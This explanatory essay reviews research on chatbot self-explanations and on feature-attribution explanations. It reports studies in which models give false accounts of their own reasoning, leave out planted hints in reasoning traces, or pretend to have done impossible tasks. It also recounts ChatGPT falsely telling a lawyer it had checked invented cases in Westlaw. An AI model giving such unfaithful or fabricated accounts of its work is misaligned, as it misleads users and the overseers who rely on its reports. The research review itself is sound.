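Attributions, counterfactuals and what-if curves come from calculations on the model. When a user asks a chatbot "why did you say that?", it usually replies with a self-explanation, but the way it generates this text doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how it produced the earlier answer.

### What chatbot users want to know

No published study appears to have counted how often people ask a chatbot to explain its own answers. The large studies of chat logs sort conversations by topic. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. Their 24 topics include "Asking About the Model", which eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) lists within a minor residual category.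 Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied the same topics to 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. "Asking About the Model" presumably covers "Which version are you?" as well as "Why did you say that?", so even its exact share would not give the number of explanation requests.

*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) sorts requests more finely, but it has no separate type for asking why the system gave an answer. The closest type is the "system information query", such as "can you access the internet?" or "can you lie?" An "explanation request" in this taxonomy is a question about the world, such as why the sky is blue.

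In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments from Reddit about seven chatbots and used a language model to sort the risks users described into seven categories. Problems with explainability made up 1.23% of the reports, while problems with accuracy and reliability averaged 61.3% across the seven chatbots.

The 1.23% figure is very uncertain. The language model correctly categorized 87% of the posts and comments in a test sample, so its mistakes could easily outnumber the reports in such a small category. "Accountable and transparent" was a separate category that averaged 16.1%, and some of those users may also have wanted explanations. People who complain about a wrong answer may also want to know what went wrong. Still, few users seem to bring up explanations as a problem in their own right. One user guessed that the average user "wants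 summaries, not the entire thinking logic".

In the interviews for *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), some users asked for chatbots to show their reasoning, while others wanted this to be optional.

Users also want material they can check. Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025), in *From keywords to semantics*, held focus groups with 27 people who work with research data. Participants thought a language model could tell them how a dataset related to their query, but they still wanted a page of results so they could choose for themselves.

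Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions each. At first, participants rarely asked for sources, and ChatGPT supplied them in 17 of 48 tasks. The researchers then showed them example prompts that asked for sources, how confident ChatGPT was, or why its answer might be wrong. After that, participants requested sources more often and received them in 30 tasks. Like the users of the bird app, they seldom made such requests until someone suggested them.

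A chatbot may also fail to tell users about its limits. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines programming chats in which users requested something the chatbot could not do. The chatbot replied in one of five ways: it refused, answered with qualifications, steered the user to a different task, attempted the task without mentioning the limitation, or pretended to have done what the user asked. A user who received either of the last two replies would learn nothing about the limit.

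### What a chatbot does when asked "why?"

The refused applicant's −12 for the number of accounts was a measurement of the model that made the decision. Suppose the bank instead pastes the application into a chatbot, which recommends refusal, and the applicant asks why. The model processes the whole conversation, including the new question, and writes a likely or well-rated continuation. It might write that six accounts suggest financial strain, which is a sensible thing to say about this applicant whether or not the number of accounts affected the recommendation.

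A chatbot's account of its own answer could be true, since the model can use some of the internal results it computed from the earlier text when it writes the explanation. But its training data contain vast numbers of human explanations and hardly any correct descriptions of its own computations. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and raters can judge whether an explanation is clear and convincing but not whether it matches how the model produced its answer.

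Kim and colleagues distinguish explaining why an answer is correct from explaining how the model arrived at it. A chatbot's account of its own answer can be a good explanation of the first kind even if it isn't one of the second. A student who asks "why is it 1789?" usually wants the first kind, and can check it in a history book. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot recommended rejecting an applicant because of their surname needs the second kind.

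Nine of the 16 interview participants mistakenly thought that ChatGPT's responses described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the answer came in steps, and others because it cited sources. The researchers had classed at least four of the nine as having high knowledge of language models. Three other participants firmly rejected the idea, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". Another thought that the explanations described "how a normal person would reach the answer".

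### How a model added 36 and 59

An example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, closely fits that last description. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, traced which internal patterns contributed to the answer, and checked their findings by altering patterns in the original model.

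Researchers found that the model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the sum. The other worked out the last digit, using a pattern that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and indicates that the result ends in 5. Together, the two results determine the answer. For instance, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95.

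When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers found no sign of this method in the model's computation. They suggest the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, because its training text shows how people explain addition but not how a language model can best add.

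The reply's arithmetic is correct and would help a child learn to add, but the reply does not accurately describe how the chatbot produced the answer. A reader could not discover this by checking the steps, because every step is correct.

This is a single case involving a 2024 model, and the researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case shows that a model can give a false account of itself without any pressure to do so, but not how often this happens.

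### Planting a hint

To estimate how often accounts are unfaithful, researchers need many cases in which they know at least one thing that influenced the answer. They can arrange this by adding the influence themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. Since the hint was the only change, it probably caused the switch.
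4. Read the model's explanation and check whether it mentions the hint.

The score is the share of these switches for which the explanation acknowledges the hint. In the loan example, a bank employee could submit the same application twice, adding "I'm inclined to refuse this one" the second time. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal and the explanation cites only the six accounts, it has left out the remark that changed the recommendation.

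Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used several hints of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One hint was to make A the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the hint, and only one mentioned it. The others justified the hinted option by its supposed merits.

Newer models often write a *reasoning trace* before they answer, a long text in which they work through the problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models mention hints from the prompt in these traces. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

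These scores are much better than one in 426, though the hints were different, and both models are now well behind the best available. The scores may also understate how much traces reveal in general. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When a task is too hard for the model to solve without intermediate steps, it has to write some of them in the trace, which makes them much harder to leave out.

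This defence doesn't apply to an explanation written after the answer, because the model produced the answer without it.

An explanation can also pass the hint test just by mentioning the hint, even if everything else in it is invented. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. Researchers now study how reliable such tests are, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for evaluating existing measures of how faithful reasoning traces are.

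### Predicting the model's other answers

A different test sets aside what happened inside the model. If an explanation gives the model's real criteria, a person who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will say about similar cases. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*:

1. Show a person a question and the model's answer.
2. Ask the person to predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question.
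3. Show the model's explanation and ask for a prediction again.
4. Compare both predictions with what the model actually answers.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 people predict its behavior. They measured the gain as accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. All the questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would be right about half the time.

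With explanations, the accuracy of people's predictions rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. But people felt they understood the model far better, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Part of the gain in accuracy could come from considering the question a second time.

The gain depended on how the researchers had changed the question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when they added a relevant fact, but hardly changed when language models wrote the changed questions. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. For example, one participant read that a national programme provides free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict how the model would answer a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch at school.

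Other explanations misled people. In one case, the model's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from it that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an explanation that was persuasive but did not determine the model's next answer.

The same explanations helped other language models much more. When Hong and Roth had a weaker language model make the predictions, explanations raised its accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. A stronger one gained about 15 points, partly because it already predicted well without them. So the explanations contain information about the model's behaviour. But the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so its gains are weak evidence of how much people would learn from the same text.

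Explanations written after the answer improved prediction about as much as step-by-step reasoning did. The average gains were 31.5 and 30.2 points, respectively, for the weaker language model, and 15.6 and 14.9 for the stronger one. Such an explanation can therefore be useful for prediction even though the model reached its answer without it.

An explanation can predict a chatbot's answers without describing how it produced them. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59, in which the model carries the one, is false, but it predicts the model's answer to every sum that the model gets right. Such an account may be enough for someone who only wants to know what the chatbot will say next, but not for an auditor who needs to rule out an improper influence, because that influence may matter only in cases nobody has tried.

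### Training models to report on themselves

If models learn false accounts from human text, developers could try to train them on true ones, but they would need to know which accounts are true. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by creating the process that the models had to report. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between flats or between loans, for example, according to randomly chosen weights for each attribute. The models saw examples of choices but not the weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that roughly matched the weights they had learned. Further training on correct reports made their reports more accurate, including about decisions that the researchers had not trained them to make.

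A model that could do this reliably could tell the loan applicant how heavily it had weighed income and accounts. But an experimenter had installed these preferences in a simple form, and preferences a model acquires in ordinary training may be much harder to describe.

Interpretability methods are another source of correct accounts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models on the results of such methods, so that they learn to describe, for instance, which parts of an input affected their output. Models learned to explain their own computations better than other models could, even more capable ones. This is evidence that a model has some useful access to its own workings. But the training examples come from measurements, so the accounts can inherit the measurements' faults, including those described earlier for attributions.

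*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to get models to admit specific failings. After each answer, a version of GPT-5 wrote a separate report stating whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the report only for honesty, so an admission could not lower the reward for the answer. Across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. Such a confession would be better suited to answering "did you ignore anything I asked for?" than "why did you choose this?"

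How researchers ask also matters, because a model could answer many questions about itself by describing chatbots in general. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) addresses this by instructing a model to describe what it would actually do in a scenario, not what a generic AI system would do. It also asks the model what it is uncertain about.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a more forceful approach. The user asks whether the model might have unusual habits, and the researchers write the beginning of the reply, such as "Yes. A quirk worth flagging is that every so often I", which the model has to complete. This may bring out a habit that an open question would miss, but a model with no hidden habit would also have to finish the sentence somehow. To interpret the reply, readers need to know what an ordinary model writes after the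 same opening.

### The most helpful explanation came from another model

Users can't run any of these tests during a chat. They must decide whether to believe the answer based only on the answer itself and whatever explanation comes with it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this decision with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would usually struggle to solve the problem themselves.

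Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and received a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an after-the-fact explanation that argued for the answer, or one that argued both for and against it.

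| What participants saw | Rated helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

"Helpful" here means that the explanation helped the participant understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument was rated highest, at 83.0%, but it had the least basis for describing that process, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it to argue that R1's answer was correct. The trace came from the model that solved the problem, yet only 56.5% of its ratings were favourable. Participants evidently rated how well the text made sense of the answer, since they could not judge where the answer came from.

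Seeing the trace seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as seeing the two-sided explanation did. People who saw the trace accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, a gap of 21 percentage points. The gap was also 21 points for the two-sided explanation, and 6 for the answer alone. Overall, the trace and two-sided groups each judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. This makes it less clear than Palod and colleagues suggest that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

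The trace made one group accept more right answers but didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. The two-sided explanation made the other group somewhat more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones. The second result is better where a wrong answer, such as a wrong drug dose, does serious harm.

Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

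false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

They write that traces and one-sided explanations raised false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in their figures false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 41.9% for the trace. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge. People shown the one-sided explanation did accept more wrong answers, 58.0% compared with 54.2%, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance.

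The difference in helpfulness ratings is much larger and harder to dismiss. Those ratings were also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers that came with an unhelpful trace were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a useful warning. Developers who replace a confusing trace with a smooth summary may remove this warning, and the leading companies now generally show summaries.

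R1 was released in January 2025, and the researchers chose the problems so that half of its answers would be wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes on exam questions like these. People who accept every answer will therefore be right more often than in the experiment, but they will get less practice noticing the remaining errors.

### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions that most people get wrong. Participants saw answers from "Theta", an invented chatbot that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

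| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions on which the wrong answer seems plausible.

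A fluent justification is little evidence that an answer is correct. When the researchers asked ChatGPT why wrong answers were correct, it supplied reasons. Three of these 12 explanations contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those that came with consistent ones. So some readers do notice when an explanation contradicts itself, but this doesn't help when a false explanation is consistent.

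Explanations also discouraged further questions. Participants chose to write Theta a follow-up question for 65.3% of the wrong answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources, but for 27.6% of those with an explanation. A low number of follow-up questions in a chat log is therefore poor evidence that users have learned what they needed to know.

A reader can check sources without knowing anything about the model. But sources don't show how the model reached its answer, and a system may add them afterwards, as the researchers did here. Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click on any links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

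The links in this experiment were also real and relevant, but in their interviews, Kim and colleagues saw broken links and pages that lacked the relevant information. In 4 of 30 tasks, even people who checked their sources ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

### A lawyer asks about ChatGPT's sources

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research an airline passenger's injury claim and asked it to check its own answers. The court filing cited cases that did not exist.

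Screenshots in the court record show Schwartz asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and what its source was. ChatGPT apologised for the earlier confusion and said that it had double-checked and that the case could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. When Schwartz then asked whether the other cases were fake, ChatGPT replied that they were real too.

Schwartz told the court that he had relied on ChatGPT's assurance that its content was reliable. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

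Schwartz asked sensible questions, including a request for sources, which helped people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But ChatGPT had no connection to either database, so it could not have done the "double-checking" it described. Many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find. Opening such links would have exposed the invented cases within minutes.

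## What do users wrongly conclude when the explanation does not fit the question?

ChatGPT gave Steven Schwartz false answers, and he believed them. People can also draw false conclusions from a correct explanation when they use it to answer a question it doesn't address. For example, the refused applicant sees "accounts −12" and opens another account. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to find out how these out-of-scope conclusions arise. They then built a chatbot to correct such conclusions and tested it online with 316 people.

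### Four questions, three explanations

The nine interviewees had no formal training in machine learning, and all had applied for a credit card. They looked at the case of "Alex", who had asked for a higher credit limit and scored 31 when he needed 50. They saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of what-if curves for Alex, one at a time. After two minutes with each, they used only that explanation to answer the four questions from the credit example, on ranking, effect (for or against), direction (up or down) and action, and described how they had reached each answer.

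No single explanation could answer all four questions. The attribution covered ranking and effect, the counterfactual covered action, and the what-if curves covered direction and action. People generally read an explanation correctly when it contained the answer. When it did not, they rarely noticed, and derived an answer from an assumption about how the explanation worked.

| Explanation | What people inferred from it | Their assumption | People (of 9) |
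|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Whether raising a feature would help | A contribution's sign and size show what a change would do | 4 |
| Attribution | What to change | The sign shows which way to change the feature | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | The features in the smallest change are the most important | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a feature counted for or against Alex | A feature that has to rise must have counted against him | 4 |
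| Counterfactual | Whether raising a feature would help | Its effect continues in the same direction | 1 |
| What-if curves | Which features mattered most | The size or shape of a curve shows importance | 9 |
| What-if curves | Whether a feature counted for or against Alex | The curve's position at his current value shows this | 6 |
| What-if curves | How the model treats other applicants | Their curves have the same trends and slopes | 9 |

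These guesses are reasonable and sometimes right. Earlier sections explained why a minus sign gives no direction and why neither a counterfactual nor a steep curve ranks the features. The other assumptions can also be wrong. The refused applicant's income of 30,000 added 5 points compared with a reference applicant who earns 20,000, although users might think it counted against the applicant because the counterfactual raises it to 44,000. Someone with three accounts is at the peak of the accounts curve, but the number of accounts contributes nothing to their score if the reference applicant also has three.

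The assumption that everyone's curves look alike holds in the two-feature example because that model adds separate terms for income and accounts. It may not hold for Alex's score, which came from a neural network, where the effect of one feature can depend on the others.

Xuan and colleagues accept one inference that is doubtful for the same reason. All nine people added up the gains from separate curves to work out what would happen if Alex changed several things at once. The researchers treat this as within the curves' scope, but it works only if the features don't interact. So even specialists can misjudge the scope of an explanation. The online study avoided this problem by asking for a single change.

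The interview format may have encouraged guessing, since a question like "which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that the explanation contains the answer. The online study offered "cannot tell from this explanation" as an option, but most people still did not choose it when it was correct.

### Why the right explanation left the errors in place

The interviewees then saw all three explanations side by side in a dashboard. Together, these contained the answers to all four questions, so interviewees who had made mistakes only because they lacked information could now correct them. But they tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and to judge the others by it.

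One participant ranked the features by their what-if curves and, when the attribution seemed to match, took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another believed that the number of loans had counted in Alex's favour because he was at the peak of that curve, and took the fact that the counterfactual left the number of loans unchanged as further support. A third could not make sense of the increases and decreases in the attribution, so they ignored it and relied on the curves for everything.

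Next, the interviewees used a tool-calling chatbot that answered each question with a fitting explanation. They often still made the same errors. One person still considered the features in the counterfactual important after reading an attribution that ranked them correctly. Another asked for the model's overall feature ranking and found it "very confusing" that it differed from the ranking for Alex.

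The chatbot supplied the missing information but did not explain why the earlier inference was wrong. Someone who believes that steep curves mark important features can accept an attribution's ranking and still misread curves. The interviews included only nine people, and there is no count of how many changed their minds, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

### Leaky explanations

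Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, a term borrowed from software. Programmers use abstractions to hide a system's details so they don't have to think about them. An abstraction leaks when someone still needs the hidden details.

A what-if curve does not show that the program changed one feature and held the others fixed. An applicant can use the curve to see whether a higher income would raise their score without knowing this, but they would need to know it to judge whether the curve's slope shows how much income mattered.

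People may draw their replacement assumptions from the everyday concepts they use to explain behaviour. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people use these concepts to make sense of AI too. An explanation succeeds only if people take the right information from it, and each method leaves out some of what everyday explanations include. For example, a loan officer who mentioned an applicant's six accounts would normally mean that six was too many. Someone who reads "accounts −12" may expect a similar meaning and supply one themselves.

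### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot, the *Explanation Navigator*, to correct these errors. Its design draws on research into *refutation texts*, which state a misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. Readers revise their beliefs more successfully after reading a refutation text than after the correct account alone.

Suppose the refused applicant is looking at their what-if curves and asks, "Which factor hurt me most?" The Navigator goes through four steps:

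1. It identifies what the applicant wants to know, which here is a ranking of the features.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide this, using a stored description of what the method is for, how it works and what it can't show.
3. If there is a mismatch, it explains the relevant limit. Here it would say that each curve tests one feature at a time, so the curves can't show which feature mattered most.
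4. It runs a method that can answer the question, in this case an attribution, and explains why this one fits.

The original explanation stays on the screen so the applicant can compare the two. If the original already answers the question, the Navigator replies and skips the last two steps.

X-Agent and TalkToModel choose an operation mainly from the wording of the question. The Navigator also uses the explanation the person was looking at when they asked, because the question may show that they are misreading it. Its answer includes only the limit that matters for that question, because users given a full list would have to work out which limits applied to them.

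The researchers wrote the stored descriptions and included the misreadings they had seen in the interviews, so the language model, GPT-5.1, did not have to work out each method's limits on its own. It still had to choose the right tool, and it did so for 83 of 100 randomly sampled questions. A wrong choice could give the user another explanation that doesn't fit the question.

### The online study

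The online study used attributions and what-if curves. For each type of explanation, Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions, making six groups of 51 to 54 people. In the first condition, participants saw only the explanation and a short note about what it conveyed. In the second, they used a version of the Navigator that stated the limits but did not offer a fitting explanation. In the third, they used the full Navigator.

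All participants first studied two sample applicants, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each. Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of these. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

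| Questions | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and fitting explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Attribution, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| What-if curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| What-if curves, answerable | about 76% | about 72% | about 89% |

The last row is an estimate from the overall scores that Xuan and colleagues report for the curves (40.1%, 49.2% and 72.0%).

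Without help, people were very poor at recognising unanswerable questions. With the attribution, they scored almost exactly what clicking at random would have given (about 28%). With the curves, they scored less than clicking at random would have given (a little over 20%), so they were evidently drawn to the wrong answers.

But an answer marked wrong did not always reflect a false belief. One question asked whether a higher on-time payment rate would also raise other applicants' scores. Most people would say yes from general knowledge, probably correctly. The study counts this as an error because a curve for one applicant doesn't show how other applicants' scores would change. The 16.4% therefore measures how well people knew the limits of the curves. The share who came to believe something false about the model was presumably smaller than the other 83.6%.

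Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The separate attribution scores imply overall scores of 44.3% without help and 71.6% with the full Navigator, but the paper gives 49.3% and 76.0%. It also reports no significant difference between the two chatbot groups on answerable questions about the curves, which is odd if the gap was about 17 points. The effect on unanswerable questions is large, so these discrepancies probably don't change the main finding, but the last row of the table should be read with caution.

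### Did people just learn to say "cannot tell"?

Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would get all the unanswerable questions right and all the answerable ones wrong. If the chatbots had only made people more cautious, accuracy on the answerable questions should have fallen, but with the full Navigator it rose by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation. People must have become better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

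The evidence is less clear for the group that was only told the limits of the curves. Its accuracy rose by 18 points on unanswerable questions but seems to have fallen by about 4 on answerable ones, so some of the gain may come from general caution. Telling participants the limits of attributions improved both scores.

People could also have memorised which types of question each explanation can answer. The test had only five types of question, and the chatbot's instructions included sample questions that closely resembled some of them. One sample question was whether the chart showed the most important factors for this applicant or for all applicants, and a later test question was whether a certain factor was the most important for all applicants. Memorising that a chart can't show what to change is still useful to someone who has been refused credit, but it may not help them with a different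 chart, which the study did not test.

Only the chatbot groups were told to find out what the explanation "can or cannot provide". Everyone knew the quiz would include questions about whether the chart gave enough information, but the chatbot groups got more practice and spent about six minutes longer on the study. The comparison with the unaided group may therefore exaggerate the effect of the chatbots' replies.

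The two chatbot groups make a fairer comparison because they had the same instructions and chatted for similar lengths of time. Adding a fitting explanation raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 16 points for attributions and 26 for curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two explanations helps people see what the original one lacks. Someone who has seen a ranking of the features may more easily accept that a set of curves doesn't rank them.

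The study can't show whether people also needed to hear about the limits, because no group received the fitting explanation alone. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because the interviews had already shown that the fitting explanation alone did not reliably correct people. But there were only nine interviewees, and they had spent much longer forming their own interpretations. A fourth condition would have shown whether a developer can skip the third step.

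In the Navigator study, 77.5% of the questions participants typed or clicked were also classed as out of scope, meaning the explanation couldn't answer them. This figure doesn't show how often people would ask such questions on their own, because participants had to ask at least ten questions, averaged only 11 or 12, and were told to look for limitations. A language model sorted the questions, and some of those it classed as out of scope were about the meaning of a term.

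People who were told only what the attribution could not show rated it as less detailed than people who had no chatbot did, though both groups saw the same chart. The rating recovered when the Navigator also supplied a fitting explanation. A company that judges explanations by user satisfaction might remove the warning about limits, even though it makes people better informed.

### Explanations that are easy to read

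Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness with other explanations in an earlier experiment, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four types of explanation for models that predicted someone's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. For each type, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation settled one statement and left the other open.

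| Explanation | Correct on what it showed |
|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes as two features vary | 85% |
| Chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a decision tree or an equation | 50% |

"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it for only 1.9 on average. They did best with the counterfactual, correctly choosing "cannot infer" 39% of the time. They did worse with the two charts, although they understood these explanations best and rated them easiest. From the importance chart, for example, many concluded that raising a feature would raise the predicted risk, but the chart showed only how much the model relied on that feature.

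The researchers conclude that highly comprehensible explanations are more likely to mislead. The pattern fits this conclusion, but each explanation had its own statements, and some may have been harder than others. People confused by a counterfactual might also choose "cannot infer" because they don't know the answer, which would look like understanding. The least confident participants chose it slightly more often than average, but the difference was not significant.

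Users' confidence did not reliably show whether they were right. When the explanation settled a statement, people who were right felt surer than people who were wrong. But when it left the statement open, people who saw that they couldn't infer the answer were less sure than those who invented one. This difference was significant for the importance chart and the model itself. Asking users how confident they are would therefore miss some of the people who most need correcting.

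### The illusion of understanding

People overrate how well they understand complicated things, such as crossbows or the tides, and lower their rating after trying to explain the details. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether attributions produce this illusion.

Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Coloured cells showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. Participants could load more requests or invent their own. They had to work out how the model behaved in general, which is a global question, from these local explanations. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

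| Stage | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants had to predict the model's output for new cases. They answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, when guessing would have given 1.86. Once the online participants saw this, their ratings fell below those they had given before seeing any attributions.

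Some of that fall can be explained without the illusion, because anyone who learns that they got three out of eight will probably rate themselves lower. The online group also already rated its understanding at 4.33 without any explanations. No group took the test without attributions, so the study can't show how much the attributions helped. The drop in the moderated group after writing is better evidence of the illusion, because those participants had only tried to put their understanding into words, and nobody had told them they were wrong.

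Six participants thought aloud, and their comments show how the false beliefs arose. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that gender also affected those predictions. Others, like some of the credit interviewees, assumed that a feature would always affect predictions in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

People can also overestimate how much an explanation helps them act. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared what people thought explanations enabled them to do with how they performed on a test. In its preliminary results, people thought Shapley explanations showed them how to change an outcome, but only counterfactuals and transparent explanations of the model significantly helped them do it. But counterfactuals also made people worse at working out the model's general behaviour,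 perhaps by drawing attention to the features that could be changed.

### Data scientists make similar mistakes

Training in machine learning doesn't prevent these errors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, as the credit example does. All had a tutorial on their tool.

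The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One saw the jump, admitted not knowing why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense". Participants spotted an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of suspicion or confusion as spotting a problem. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

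Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in a chart for a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model just as ready for use.

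Several of the observed data scientists trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One said, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right". A follow-up paper, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), relates such behaviour to *bounded rationality*, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an interpretation that seems good enough. Experience helped somewhat, as survey participants with more years in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

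### Is the explanation or the reader at fault?

Readers failed to question the jump at age 38. The chart displayed it correctly, and the tool was meant to help them find such oddities. More information about the chart's scope would not have helped those who saw the jump and explained it away.

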